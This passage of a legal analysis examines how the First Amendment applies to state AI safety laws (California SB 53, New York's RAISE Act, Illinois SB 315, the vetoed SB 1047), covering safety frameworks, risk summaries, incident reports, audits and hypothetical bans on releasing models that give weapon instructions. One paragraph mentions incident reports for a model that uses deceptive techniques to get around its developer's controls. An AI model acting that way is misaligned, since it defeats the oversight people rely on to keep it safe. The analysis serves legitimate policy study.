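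SB 261, the climate-risk disclosure law, fared worst. The majority held that it required "subjective ideological assessments" and made companies answer a "speculative and contested policy question". A company would have to predict future legislation, lawsuits and damage to its reputation, and say how climate change should influence its strategy. California had argued that the law requires companies to report what they are doing, not what they think. According to Mondaq's *What's Next for SB 253 and SB 261*, the state's lawyer said that a company can report supply problems caused by the war in Ukraine without taking a position on the war, and could report that climate change poses no material risk to it. The majority was not persuaded and, applying strict scrutiny, found that the state could have offered incentives for voluntary disclosure or regulated emissions directly.

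The ruling is a prediction about a case that has not reached trial. The lower court must also decide whether the rest of SB 253 can stand without the Scope 3 requirements. WilmerHale expected at least one side to seek further review.

### Publishing a safety plan and following it

*Sanchez* did not involve AI, so how it applies to SB 53 has to be inferred. The safety framework is probably the easiest published document for California to defend. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published one before any state required it. For these companies, publishing a framework is much like posting terms of service. It describes the company's own practices, mostly in words the company chooses.

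Akerman took a similar view of the Illinois law, writing before Pritzker signed SB 315 and before *Sanchez*. In its view, the required documents describe internal processes and outside events rather than take ideological positions. It also contrasted them with the reports in *X Corp.*, reasoning that few people dispute that a developer should have a policy for preventing mass deaths.

SB 53 lists the topics a framework must cover and defines the risk it must address. A developer that thinks a model escaping human control is science fiction still has to describe how it approaches the possibility. It could object, as X did, that it must explain itself in categories the state chose. California could answer that the developer is free to write that it considers the risk remote and does little about it, but the state made the same kind of argument for SB 261 and lost. SB 53 differs from SB 261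 because a framework mainly describes procedures, such as which tests a company runs and who can stop a release. A reader can compare those with what the company does.

It is also unclear whether a framework is commercial speech. In *Sanchez*, emissions figures qualified partly because investors use them. Some of an AI company's customers and investors would want to know about its safety procedures, but SB 53 exists mainly to protect bystanders, such as the victims of a biological attack, who may never have bought anything from the developer. If a court held that the framework was not commercial speech, California would have to satisfy strict scrutiny even to require a fairly dry account of procedures.

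The duty to follow the framework raises less of a speech problem because it governs what the developer does. *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991) involved a loosely similar duty. Two newspapers promised a political consultant, Dan Cohen, that they would not name him as a source, then named him. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that the First Amendment did not prevent him from suing over the broken promise, because the law on promises applies to everyone and the newspapers had chosen what to promise.

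A developer could argue that SB 53 forced it to make a promise. But the developer chooses most of the content, and it can change the framework if it publishes the change and its reasons. The rule may affect how companies write their plans more than it restricts speech, because a developer that faces a $1 million penalty for breaking a specific commitment has a reason to make vague ones.

Enforcement could affect outputs in one situation. Suppose a developer states in its framework that its model will refuse detailed questions about nerve agents, and later loosens the model's filter without changing the document. A penalty would then punish the developer for allowing certain outputs. California could reply that it was enforcing the developer's published commitment and had not written the filter's rules itself.

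### Whether a risk summary resembles a climate-risk report

The required summaries of catastrophic risk are the part of SB 53 most vulnerable to a challenge based on *Sanchez*. A developer could argue that they resemble the climate reports in several ways.

Safety plans and risk assessments both require predictions. No AI model has caused a disaster of the size SB 53 describes, so an assessment has to estimate the likelihood of an event that has never happened. Whether a model contributes to a biological attack also depends on who tries to use it, what equipment they have and how competent they are. A developer knows even less about these people than a manufacturer knows about its suppliers' emissions.

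Both subjects are also disputed. Many researchers take catastrophic AI risk seriously, while others have called it a distraction from present harms. Yann LeCun called the idea that AI threatens humanity ridiculous when he was Meta's chief AI scientist. A developer that agrees with him might object to having to use the term "catastrophic risk" in a published document. In 2015 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled for manufacturers that objected to a label for similar reasons. A federal rule had required companies to state publicly that certain products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'", a reference to minerals that might have financed war in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The court thought the phrase made them confess moral responsibility for the war.

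The developer would then challenge the state's evidence. In *Sanchez*, the state could cite studies showing that Scope 1 and 2 reports reduce emissions, but it had nothing comparable for the other reports. California can't show that risk summaries have prevented AI disasters, and it may never be able to. Under *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, the state bears the risk of that uncertainty when strict scrutiny applies.

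California's best reply begins with the fact that SB 53 requires developers to summarize the results of assessments they carried out under their own frameworks. Many of those assessments are technical tests of the developer's own product. A developer might measure how often a model can break into a computer network, or how much it helps people with limited training plan laboratory work. Like a Scope 1 emissions figure, a published score records something that has already happened inside the company. SB 261, by contrast, required companies to report on legislation and public opinion, which can't be tested in a laboratory.

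Letting developers design their own assessments also helps the state's case, but only to a limited extent. SB 261 used a reporting format that financial institutions and other businesses had helped develop as a voluntary standard. The U.C. Berkeley Center for Consumer Law & Economic Justice's *Brief of Amicus Curiae* raised this point in support of the law, but the law failed anyway. SB 53 gives companies more room because each developer sets its own thresholds and chooses its own tests, but a company must still reach some conclusion about danger.

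California would have a better argument under strict scrutiny than it had in the climate case. Preventing mass deaths is a compelling interest, although the state must still show that the danger is real. The alternatives that defeated the climate laws also seem less useful here. The state can't easily produce its own estimate of the risk from an unreleased model, because only the developer has the model and the test results. Voluntary disclosure has been uneven. For example, xAI published a draft safety framework in February 2025, said it would revise it within three months, and missed that deadline.

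The remaining alternative is direct regulation, as the majority in *Sanchez* suggested when it said California could limit emissions. For AI, that would mean binding safety standards for models, which developers would probably find more burdensome than a summary. A state would also need much of the same information to write sensible standards. Disclosure is therefore a reasonable first step, but a court might still hold that a state may not compel speech merely because regulating conduct is harder.

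Imagine a developer that publishes three sentences about a new model:

- The model scored 62 percent on a test of virology knowledge, below the company's limit of 80 percent.
- The model therefore does not materially increase the chance of a biological attack.
- The remaining risk is acceptable in light of the model's benefits.

The score is a fact about the company's own product, and a court that follows *Sanchez* could treat it much like an emissions figure if it also accepts that the information is commercial. The claim about an attack is a prediction that depends on other people's behavior. The third sentence is a value judgment, and an order to write it would closely resemble SB 261. SB 53 does not clearly require that sentence, but it comes close, because a framework must explain how the developer decides before release whether its safeguards are adequate.

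California would be safest reading the law as requiring only the test results and a description of the company's response. On that reading, the summaries have a fair chance of surviving. If the state insisted on an overall judgment of how dangerous a model is, *Sanchez* would be a serious obstacle.

New York and Illinois are outside the Ninth Circuit, so judges there may reason differently. But the Seventh Circuit, whose rulings bind federal courts in Illinois, has also set a precedent that is unhelpful to the state. In 2006 it struck down an Illinois law requiring stores to put an "18" sticker on sexually explicit video games, holding that the sticker conveyed a subjective opinion and not a simple fact. The Ninth Circuit later held the same about California's label for violent games.

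### Reports that only the government reads

SB 53's incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from the state's public records law. Confidentiality does not remove the First Amendment issue, as *NetChoice v. Bonta* shows. The Supreme Court reached a similar conclusion about the right to associate privately in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021). It held 6–3 that California violated this right by requiring charities to give its attorney general the names of their major donors in confidence, partly because the state collected the names from tens of thousands of charities and rarely used them to investigate fraud.

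Still, a report to a regulator is usually easier to defend than a public statement, because it does not put the government's message in front of the company's customers or draw the company into a public argument. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected an investment manager's objection to reporting its holdings to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The court considered it important that the audience was the agency itself. Governments routinely require airlines, drug companies and employers to report accidents, and courts seldom treat those duties as serious free speech problems.

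Most AI incident reports fit that tradition. If someone steals a model and people are hurt as a result, the developer has to tell the state what happened so that officials can respond. The state therefore has a specific use for the information, which California did not have in the donor case. New York and Illinois allow much less time to report than California does, but a short deadline is more of a practical burden than a speech problem. All three states would have a strong defense of these reporting requirements even if a court applied a demanding test.

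One type of incident takes more interpretation. A developer must report a model that used deceptive techniques to get around the company's controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Engineers may disagree about whether the model deceived anyone or merely made an error, and about what the episode implies for future risk. A developer could more easily object to the judgment about future risk than to a plain description of what the model did.

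The regular summaries of risk from internal use are harder to defend than incident reports, because a company must submit them even when nothing has gone wrong, and they contain its assessment of what might happen. Of the reports SB 53 requires, they are the most similar to the confidential reports in *NetChoice v. Bonta*. California would have to rely on the passage in which the court left open the possibility of requiring reports on other kinds of risk. It could add that the summaries concern models that outsiders cannot see, so the state has no other practical way to learn about those models.

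### False statements about risk

SB 53's ban on misleading statements does not require a developer to speak, but it applies even to statements outside the documents the law requires. A chief executive could violate the ban in an interview or in testimony to a legislature.

If the statement helps sell a product, California can rely on the rule that the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech. Otherwise, *United States v. Alvarez* is an obstacle, and Justice Breyer's worry in that case about selective enforcement also applies. An attorney general who believes AI is dangerous could investigate executives who play down the risk and ignore those who exaggerate it.

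The exception for reasonable statements made in good faith reduces the danger. An executive who sincerely says that fears of AI are overblown, and has some basis for saying so, has not broken the law. California's legal position is strongest when a developer misstates a checkable fact, such as claiming to have run a test that it skipped, and weaker when the dispute is about a forecast.

This rule also affects the defense of the published reports. In *Sanchez*, California argued that disclosure was needed to prevent misleading claims, but it lost that argument because it lacked evidence that companies routinely made such claims. To defend SB 53's reports on the same basis, it would need examples of developers misleading people about safety. A developer would also point out that the ban on false statements already deals with that problem without making anyone publish a report.

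### Why an audit is different

Unlike the California and New York laws, SB 315 requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028, to check whether it is complying with the law, including whether it follows its own framework. According to Akerman, the auditor may not share a financial interest with the developer and must have access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy and send copies to the state. It must keep the report for the life of the model plus five years, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

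Hiring an auditor and opening the files are conduct, so a company that objected to those steps would probably do better with arguments other than free speech. It could say that compulsory access threatens its trade secrets, or that the state is using a private firm to carry out a search that the Fourth Amendment would restrict if officials did it themselves. Courts have long accepted compulsory audits of public companies' accounts. The *Order Denying Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* from the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California notes that SB 253 also requires an independent check of emissions figures.

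Requiring the developer to publish the audit results raises the speech question. Unlike a framework, which is in the company's own words, an audit report contains someone else's judgment of the company, including any material deviations and recommendations, and the developer may strongly disagree with it. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. Public Utilities Commission* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled 5–3 that California could not make a utility include a consumer group's newsletter in its billing envelopes. A developer could argue that Illinois similarly forces it to distribute a critic's opinions on its own website.

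The comparison is limited because the newsletter discussed energy policy generally, while an audit report covers whether one company complied with the law. The company also picks its auditor and can publish a response next to the report, whereas California had chosen a group that opposed the utility. Illinois could avoid most of the objection by posting the reports on a state website, since it already receives copies. But having that option might count against the state under strict scrutiny, because it is a less restrictive way to inform the public.

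The lack of accepted standards for AI audits makes the duty harder to defend. TechNet, an industry group, warned that the bill would require "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications. Accountants can check figures against invoices under rules their profession has used for decades, but an AI auditor may have to decide whether a safeguard is adequate when experts do not agree on how to measure that. If the auditor only reports whether the company ran the tests it promised, the published summary is close to factual. If standards are still unsettled in 2028, more of each report will be the auditor's opinion, and a developer will have a better argument against having to publish it.

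## Dangerous instructions and duties not to release a model

SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and SB 315 mainly require developers to publish information and, in Illinois, to undergo audits. Two earlier bills would have prohibited some releases. Neither prohibition took effect, so no court has ruled on either. The closest precedents are cases about a manual for contract killers, a lesson in bomb-making, the burning of a draft card, and restrictions on TikTok.

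### The bans in SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act

California's SB 1047 passed both houses in August 2024. It applied mainly to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before training one, a developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down completely and write a safety protocol. Before releasing it, the developer had to assess whether it could cause a disaster and take reasonable care to prevent one. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) also prohibited a developer from releasing a model, or using it for much besides training and testing, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would "cause or materially enable a critical harm".

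New York's legislature passed a shorter version in June 2025. The *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (New York State Senate, 2025) barred large developers from deploying a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm".

| | SB 1047 | RAISE Act as first passed |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons that cause mass casualties | The same kinds of weapons, if they kill or seriously injure 100 people or do $1 billion in damage |
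| Other critical harms | Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, crimes by a model with limited human oversight, and comparably grave harms | Crimes by a model with no meaningful human intervention |
| Information available elsewhere | Excluded if an ordinary person could reasonably get it without such a model | No express exclusion |
| Harm inflicted by another person | Counts if the model materially enabled it | Counts only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor and the harm was foreseeable and preventable |
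| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of the cost of the training compute, then 30 percent, if the violation causes harm or an imminent threat | $10 million, then $30 million |

Neither ban required the state to prove that the developer intended or knew of any harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) treats New York's ban as strict liability. That seems a little too strong, because a court would still have had to decide whether the risk was unreasonable, much as in a negligence case.

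Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. According to Longterm Wiki's *SB 1047*, he objected that it regulated models by size and cost instead of the risks of their use. City & State (2025) reported that New York Governor Kathy Hochul got legislators to rewrite the RAISE Act using SB 53 as the base. In her approval message, she objected to broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*).

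Some opponents of SB 1047 did object on free speech grounds. *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, from the industry group Chamber of Progress, called an earlier version of the bill a prior restraint on code. A prior restraint is a government order or licensing rule that stops speech before publication. The term fits SB 1047 loosely, since developers did not need permission to release a model. It would fit better if the attorney general had obtained an injunction against a release, which both bills allowed.

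Law professors Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein replied to such critics in June 2024 in *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*. They disagreed about whether SB 1047 was good policy but agreed that the speech objection was weak.

### A hypothetical ban

Suppose a state bars developers from releasing any model that can give an untrained person usable instructions for a weapon that could kill hundreds of people. A developer can comply by adding safeguards that reliably block the instructions. The state does not have to prove that the developer wanted an attack or knew that anyone was planning one.

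If chatbot outputs are not speech, this ban raises few First Amendment problems. Bartholdi (2026) argues in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* that these outputs are protected. If a court agreed, the state would probably try to show that weapon instructions belong to a category of unprotected speech.

The incitement exception fits dangerous instructions poorly because the *Brandenburg* test covers advocacy of imminent lawless action, and a neutral list of steps contains no advocacy. A recent Fourth Circuit decision, *United States v. Al-Timimi* (2026), illustrates the difference between advocacy and assistance. Days after the September 11 attacks, Ali Al-Timimi urged a group of men in Virginia to join the mujahideen and train at a militant group's camps in Pakistan, and several of them went to the camps. The court threw out his remaining convictions, and Judge James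 Wynn stressed that Al-Timimi's words urged no concrete criminal plan and "did not provide operational assistance" for any particular offense. Weapon instructions from a chatbot, by contrast, would provide assistance without encouraging anyone to use it.

### Helping someone commit a crime

The exception for speech integral to criminal conduct comes from *Giboney v. Empire Storage & Ice Co.* (1949). A union of ice peddlers in Kansas City picketed a wholesaler to make it agree to stop selling to nonunion peddlers. Such an agreement would have violated Missouri's law on restraint of trade, and the Supreme Court upheld an order against the picketing. From 1991 to 2005 the Court did not cite the case, but it began to rely on it again in 2006, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 'speech integral to criminal conduct' exception*.

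The exception needs a limit, or a legislature could make any speech a crime and then call it integral to that crime. To justify the hypothetical ban, the state therefore has to connect the release to a crime other than the release itself, such as a murder that the instructions help someone commit.

The Fourth Circuit made that connection for a book in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997). In 1993 a hired killer murdered three people in Maryland, following many of the instructions in *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers. The victims' relatives sued the publisher for aiding and abetting the murders. The court held that the First Amendment did not bar the suit, and the publisher later settled.

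The court relied heavily on the publisher's concession, made for purposes of the motion, that it intended to help criminals and knew they would use the book. The court also warned that the First Amendment might sometimes prevent liability when a publisher merely foresaw or knew that information could be misused. About 13,000 copies had been sold, according to notes hosted by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, so presumably most buyers did not use the book to commit murder. *Rice* would help a state punish a company that marketed a model to would-be attackers, but it gives much less support for punishing one that trained its model to refuse them.

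A federal law, 18 U.S.C. 842(p), deals with weapon instructions directly. It covers explosives and weapons of mass destruction, and a person can violate it in either of two ways:

- teaching or distributing the information with the intent that someone use it for a federal crime of violence, or
- giving it to a person while knowing that this person intends to use it for such a crime.

The Fourth Circuit upheld the knowledge provision 2–1 in *United States v. Arthur* (2025). Christopher Arthur sold manuals and training on how to resist a tyrannical government. An FBI informant told Arthur that federal agents had visited the informant's house and would probably return. Arthur then spent three hours teaching him to defend it, including with explosives. Arthur received 25 years in prison for this teaching and for illegal weapons found at his own home.

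Judge Steven Agee saw no functional difference between giving a would-be killer explosives and teaching him to make them. He held that the exception for speech integral to crime can apply even if the teacher does not share the criminal's purpose. But The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fourth Circuit (2-1) Upholds Ban on Teaching Any Person How to Make* (2025) reports that the court said the knowledge provision does not cover someone who publishes to a broad audience and only later learns that one reader is planning a crime.

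That limit would exclude nearly every ordinary release, because a developer does not know which of its millions of users might be planning an attack. The provision could apply if employees learned that a particular user was planning one and knowingly let the model keep helping him. It is less clear whether it would apply if a user typed his plan and only the model processed it. Prosecutors can sometimes prove knowledge by showing deliberate ignorance, but a company that seriously monitors how its model is used would have a good defense.

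Judge Roger Gregory's dissent shows why some judges would resist extending the law even that far. He thought knowledge was too easy to prove, and he would have required a criminal purpose. He argued that under the majority's rule, a professor might cancel a lecture on combustion to avoid prosecution if a prospective listener had sent a threatening letter.

### Volokh's exceptions for crime-facilitating speech

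Volokh (2004), in *Crime-Facilitating Speech*, observed that the Supreme Court had never squarely decided when the government may punish speech because it gives criminals useful information. A reader's comment on Schneier on Security (2005) quotes a draft of the rule he proposed. The First Amendment would protect such speech unless

- the speaker tells one person or a small group, knowing that they are likely to use it for a crime,
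- the speech belongs to one of the few classes with almost no lawful value, or
- it could cause extraordinarily serious harm, "on the order of a nuclear attack or a plague".

The exception for extraordinary harm fits the hypothetical ban best. It would apply even if the information had lawful uses and, at least as worded, no matter how innocent the speaker was. The exception for speech without lawful value might cover a complete set of weapon instructions, but it would not cover a whole model, which people can also use to learn chemistry or write letters.

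Relying on Volokh's rule raises several problems. It is a scholar's proposal, and under *United States v. Stevens* a state would have to show a long tradition of punishing people who innocently publish dangerous knowledge, which may be difficult. Gregory's reasoning would also rule out the exception for small groups, because that exception depends on knowledge. An attack that injures 100 people, the threshold in the first RAISE Act, is terrible but much smaller than a plague.

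Salib and colleagues are more optimistic about existing exceptions. They think the capabilities covered by SB 1047 would almost certainly count as speech integral to crime, speech that materially assists foreign terrorists, or something similar. That seems doubtful for a developer with no criminal intent. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, which concerned expert help to terrorist groups, the Court emphasized that people remained free to speak independently, and a developer that releases a model to everyone is not working with a terrorist group.

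### Regulating what a model does

A state could also argue that it is regulating conduct and only incidentally affecting speech. In *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), the Supreme Court upheld David O'Brien's conviction for burning his draft card to protest the Vietnam War. The Court reasoned that the government needed the cards to run the draft, whatever message O'Brien meant to send by burning his. The *O'Brien* test, which courts took from this case, is a form of intermediate scrutiny.

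Salib and colleagues argue that a rule like SB 1047 meets this test because it targets dangerous capabilities rather than ideas. They compare it to a ban on outdoor fires, which also applies to protesters. They think the state could keep a model off the market if testers could get it to design a biological weapon and the developer could not find a way to prevent that.

*TikTok v. Garland* (2025) offers some support. Congress had barred US companies from distributing or hosting TikTok unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. The app had about 170 million American users, and the Court assumed that the law burdened their speech. The Court still applied intermediate scrutiny and unanimously upheld the law, because Congress wanted to stop China from collecting users' data, a reason that did not depend on what anyone posted. It also accepted a reasonable prediction of future harm without proof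 that China had already used TikTok this way.

A state could cite *TikTok* to show that a law can block a whole communications product without facing strict scrutiny, and that the state need not wait for a disaster before acting. But the comparison fails on an important point, because China could misuse users' data whatever their videos said, whereas weapon instructions are dangerous because someone reads and understands them. The government also asked for *O'Brien* review in *Holder*, but the Court used a more demanding test because the law applied to the plaintiffs only when they communicated a message. *TikTok* also involved national security, on which courts defer to Congress more than to a state.

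The argument that a law regulates conduct rather than speech is stronger when no one has to read the output. SB 1047 covered a model "conducting, or providing precise instructions for conducting" certain cyberattacks. If an AI agent breaks into a power company's network by itself, its commands work like the DVD-unlocking program in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, and a court could reasonably apply intermediate scrutiny. If the model explains to a person how to break in, the harm depends on communication, as it does with the weapon instructions.

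### Capability rules and output rules

Calling the hypothetical ban a rule about capabilities does not avoid this problem. Testers find out whether a model can give usable instructions by asking for them and reading the answers. The state could instead measure whether people who use the model do better at a harmless substitute task than people who don't. This comparison would give a court better evidence of danger, but the model would still be dangerous because of what it tells people.

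A capability rule also differs from an output rule in that it applies to the developer before release and does not punish users for asking questions or repeating answers. It also favors no opinion. However, it can suppress much more lawful speech, because keeping a model off the market also blocks its essays, translations and recipes, which would remain available if developers only had to block weapon instructions. The hypothetical ban is easier to defend because developers can comply with it by adding effective safeguards, which in practice makes it similar to an output rule.

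Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, reverses the usual argument by claiming that a state would do better to regulate a model's words than the model itself. He thinks laws on the size, development and distribution of language models should face strict scrutiny, but that a state would have good support for banning AI instructions on making illegal drugs or committing murder for hire. He cites a line of appeals court decisions that applied the *O'Brien* test to instructions. *Holder* weakens his reliance on *O'Brien*, but Paradis is probably right that a narrow rule on instructions is easier to defend than a broad rule on models.

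### Open weights

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Some developers publish them so that anyone can download the model and run or modify it. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* explained why SB 1047 worried these developers. Fine-tuning can easily remove a model's safeguards, and the bill also covered modified copies, so keeping the weights private might have been the only way to comply.

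The hypothetical ban would have the same effect. A company that runs its model on its own servers can add a filter, watch for misuse and close accounts. Once it publishes the weights, it cannot do any of this to other people's copies or recall them. The ban would therefore be a heavier burden on a company that releases its model openly, but the state would also have a stronger reason to impose it.

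Whether model weights are speech is disputed. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that they usually are not because, unlike source code, they mean nothing even to an expert who reads them. He adds that courts cannot protect code merely because it conveys information about itself. The law professor Orin Kerr had earlier made the same point, noting that people can learn how a padlock works by examining it, but that doesn't make the padlock speech. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, similarly conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

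Paradis replies that people cannot read the raw data of a digital photograph either. He considers weights an encoded compilation of speech that reflects its makers' choices about what to include. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would produce very different answers from one trained only on MSNBC's.

Paradis's comparison with a photograph file shows that unreadable data can carry speech. But a photograph file reproduces one particular picture, while weights can produce texts that nobody chose. Rozenshtein seems closer to the truth about publishing weights as such. But his argument does not fully protect the ban, because he accepts that restrictions on weights could violate users' rights if they kept people from using a model. In 2024 he thought this mattered little because most people used models through the cloud. It matters more to a researcher who needs to inspect or modify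 a model, or to a user who does not want to send private documents to a company.

The policy writer Dean Ball has called for test cases on whether creating, distributing and using frontier AI is protected expression, and wants lawyers to go beyond the slogan "code is speech" (Zvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #5*). A researcher or small company that depends on open weights might make a more sympathetic plaintiff than a large developer.

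### Approval before release

A state might prefer to make developers get permission before each release. Mark and Scher consider this an administrative prior restraint. They think courts would probably allow it, even if models are speech, as long as it included procedural safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required a licensing board to act quickly, go to court promptly if it wanted to ban a film, and prove there that the film was unprotected. An AI regulator could find it hard to act quickly enough, since testing a frontier model may take weeks.

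Mark and Scher are less confident about classifying AI research to keep it secret. They expect courts to treat that as a classic prior restraint, which is presumptively unconstitutional unless publication poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

The closest case on weapons is *United States v. Progressive* (1979). A magazine planned to publish an article on how hydrogen bombs work, which its author said he had assembled from public sources and interviews. A federal judge blocked publication, although he doubted the article would let an ordinary person build a bomb. Similar information then appeared in a newspaper, and the government dropped the case before an appeals court could rule. The decision shows that a judge may stop even a publisher with no criminal intent when the possible harm is nuclear war. But it is only a preliminary ruling by one trial judge, and it was based on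 a federal statute about nuclear secrets.

### If strict scrutiny applies

Even if no weaker test applied, a state's ban could still survive strict scrutiny, which does not depend on the developer's intent. Preventing mass murder is a compelling interest, so the parties would dispute the evidence of danger and the alternatives to a ban.

The ban's wording helps the state on the first point, because it covers only models that can give usable instructions. The state would still need evidence that a person could act on them. Building a weapon also takes materials, equipment and skill, and a developer could argue that the state should control those instead. The state could answer that it needs several layers of protection because any one may fail. It could not rely only on punishing the attacker, since punishment would come after people had died.

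The state would find it harder to justify restricting information that is already in libraries. Gregory cited a 1997 Justice Department report that found detailed bomb-making instructions in legitimate reference books. Keeping a model from repeating those instructions would restrict speech and protect few people. SB 1047's exclusion for public information was a sensible response to this problem, and a similar exclusion would make the hypothetical ban much safer from a First Amendment challenge.

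The exclusion would leave a difficult case, in which a model collects facts from a hundred scientific papers, corrects the errors and explains the result to an attacker who could not have understood the originals. Each fact would be public, but an ordinary person could not reasonably have assembled them. A court would probably find that the ban added little protection if it looked at each fact separately, but it could find that the model had supplied what the attacker lacked if it looked at the finished instructions. The state would have the better argument if its tests compared people using the model with people using only a library and the internet.
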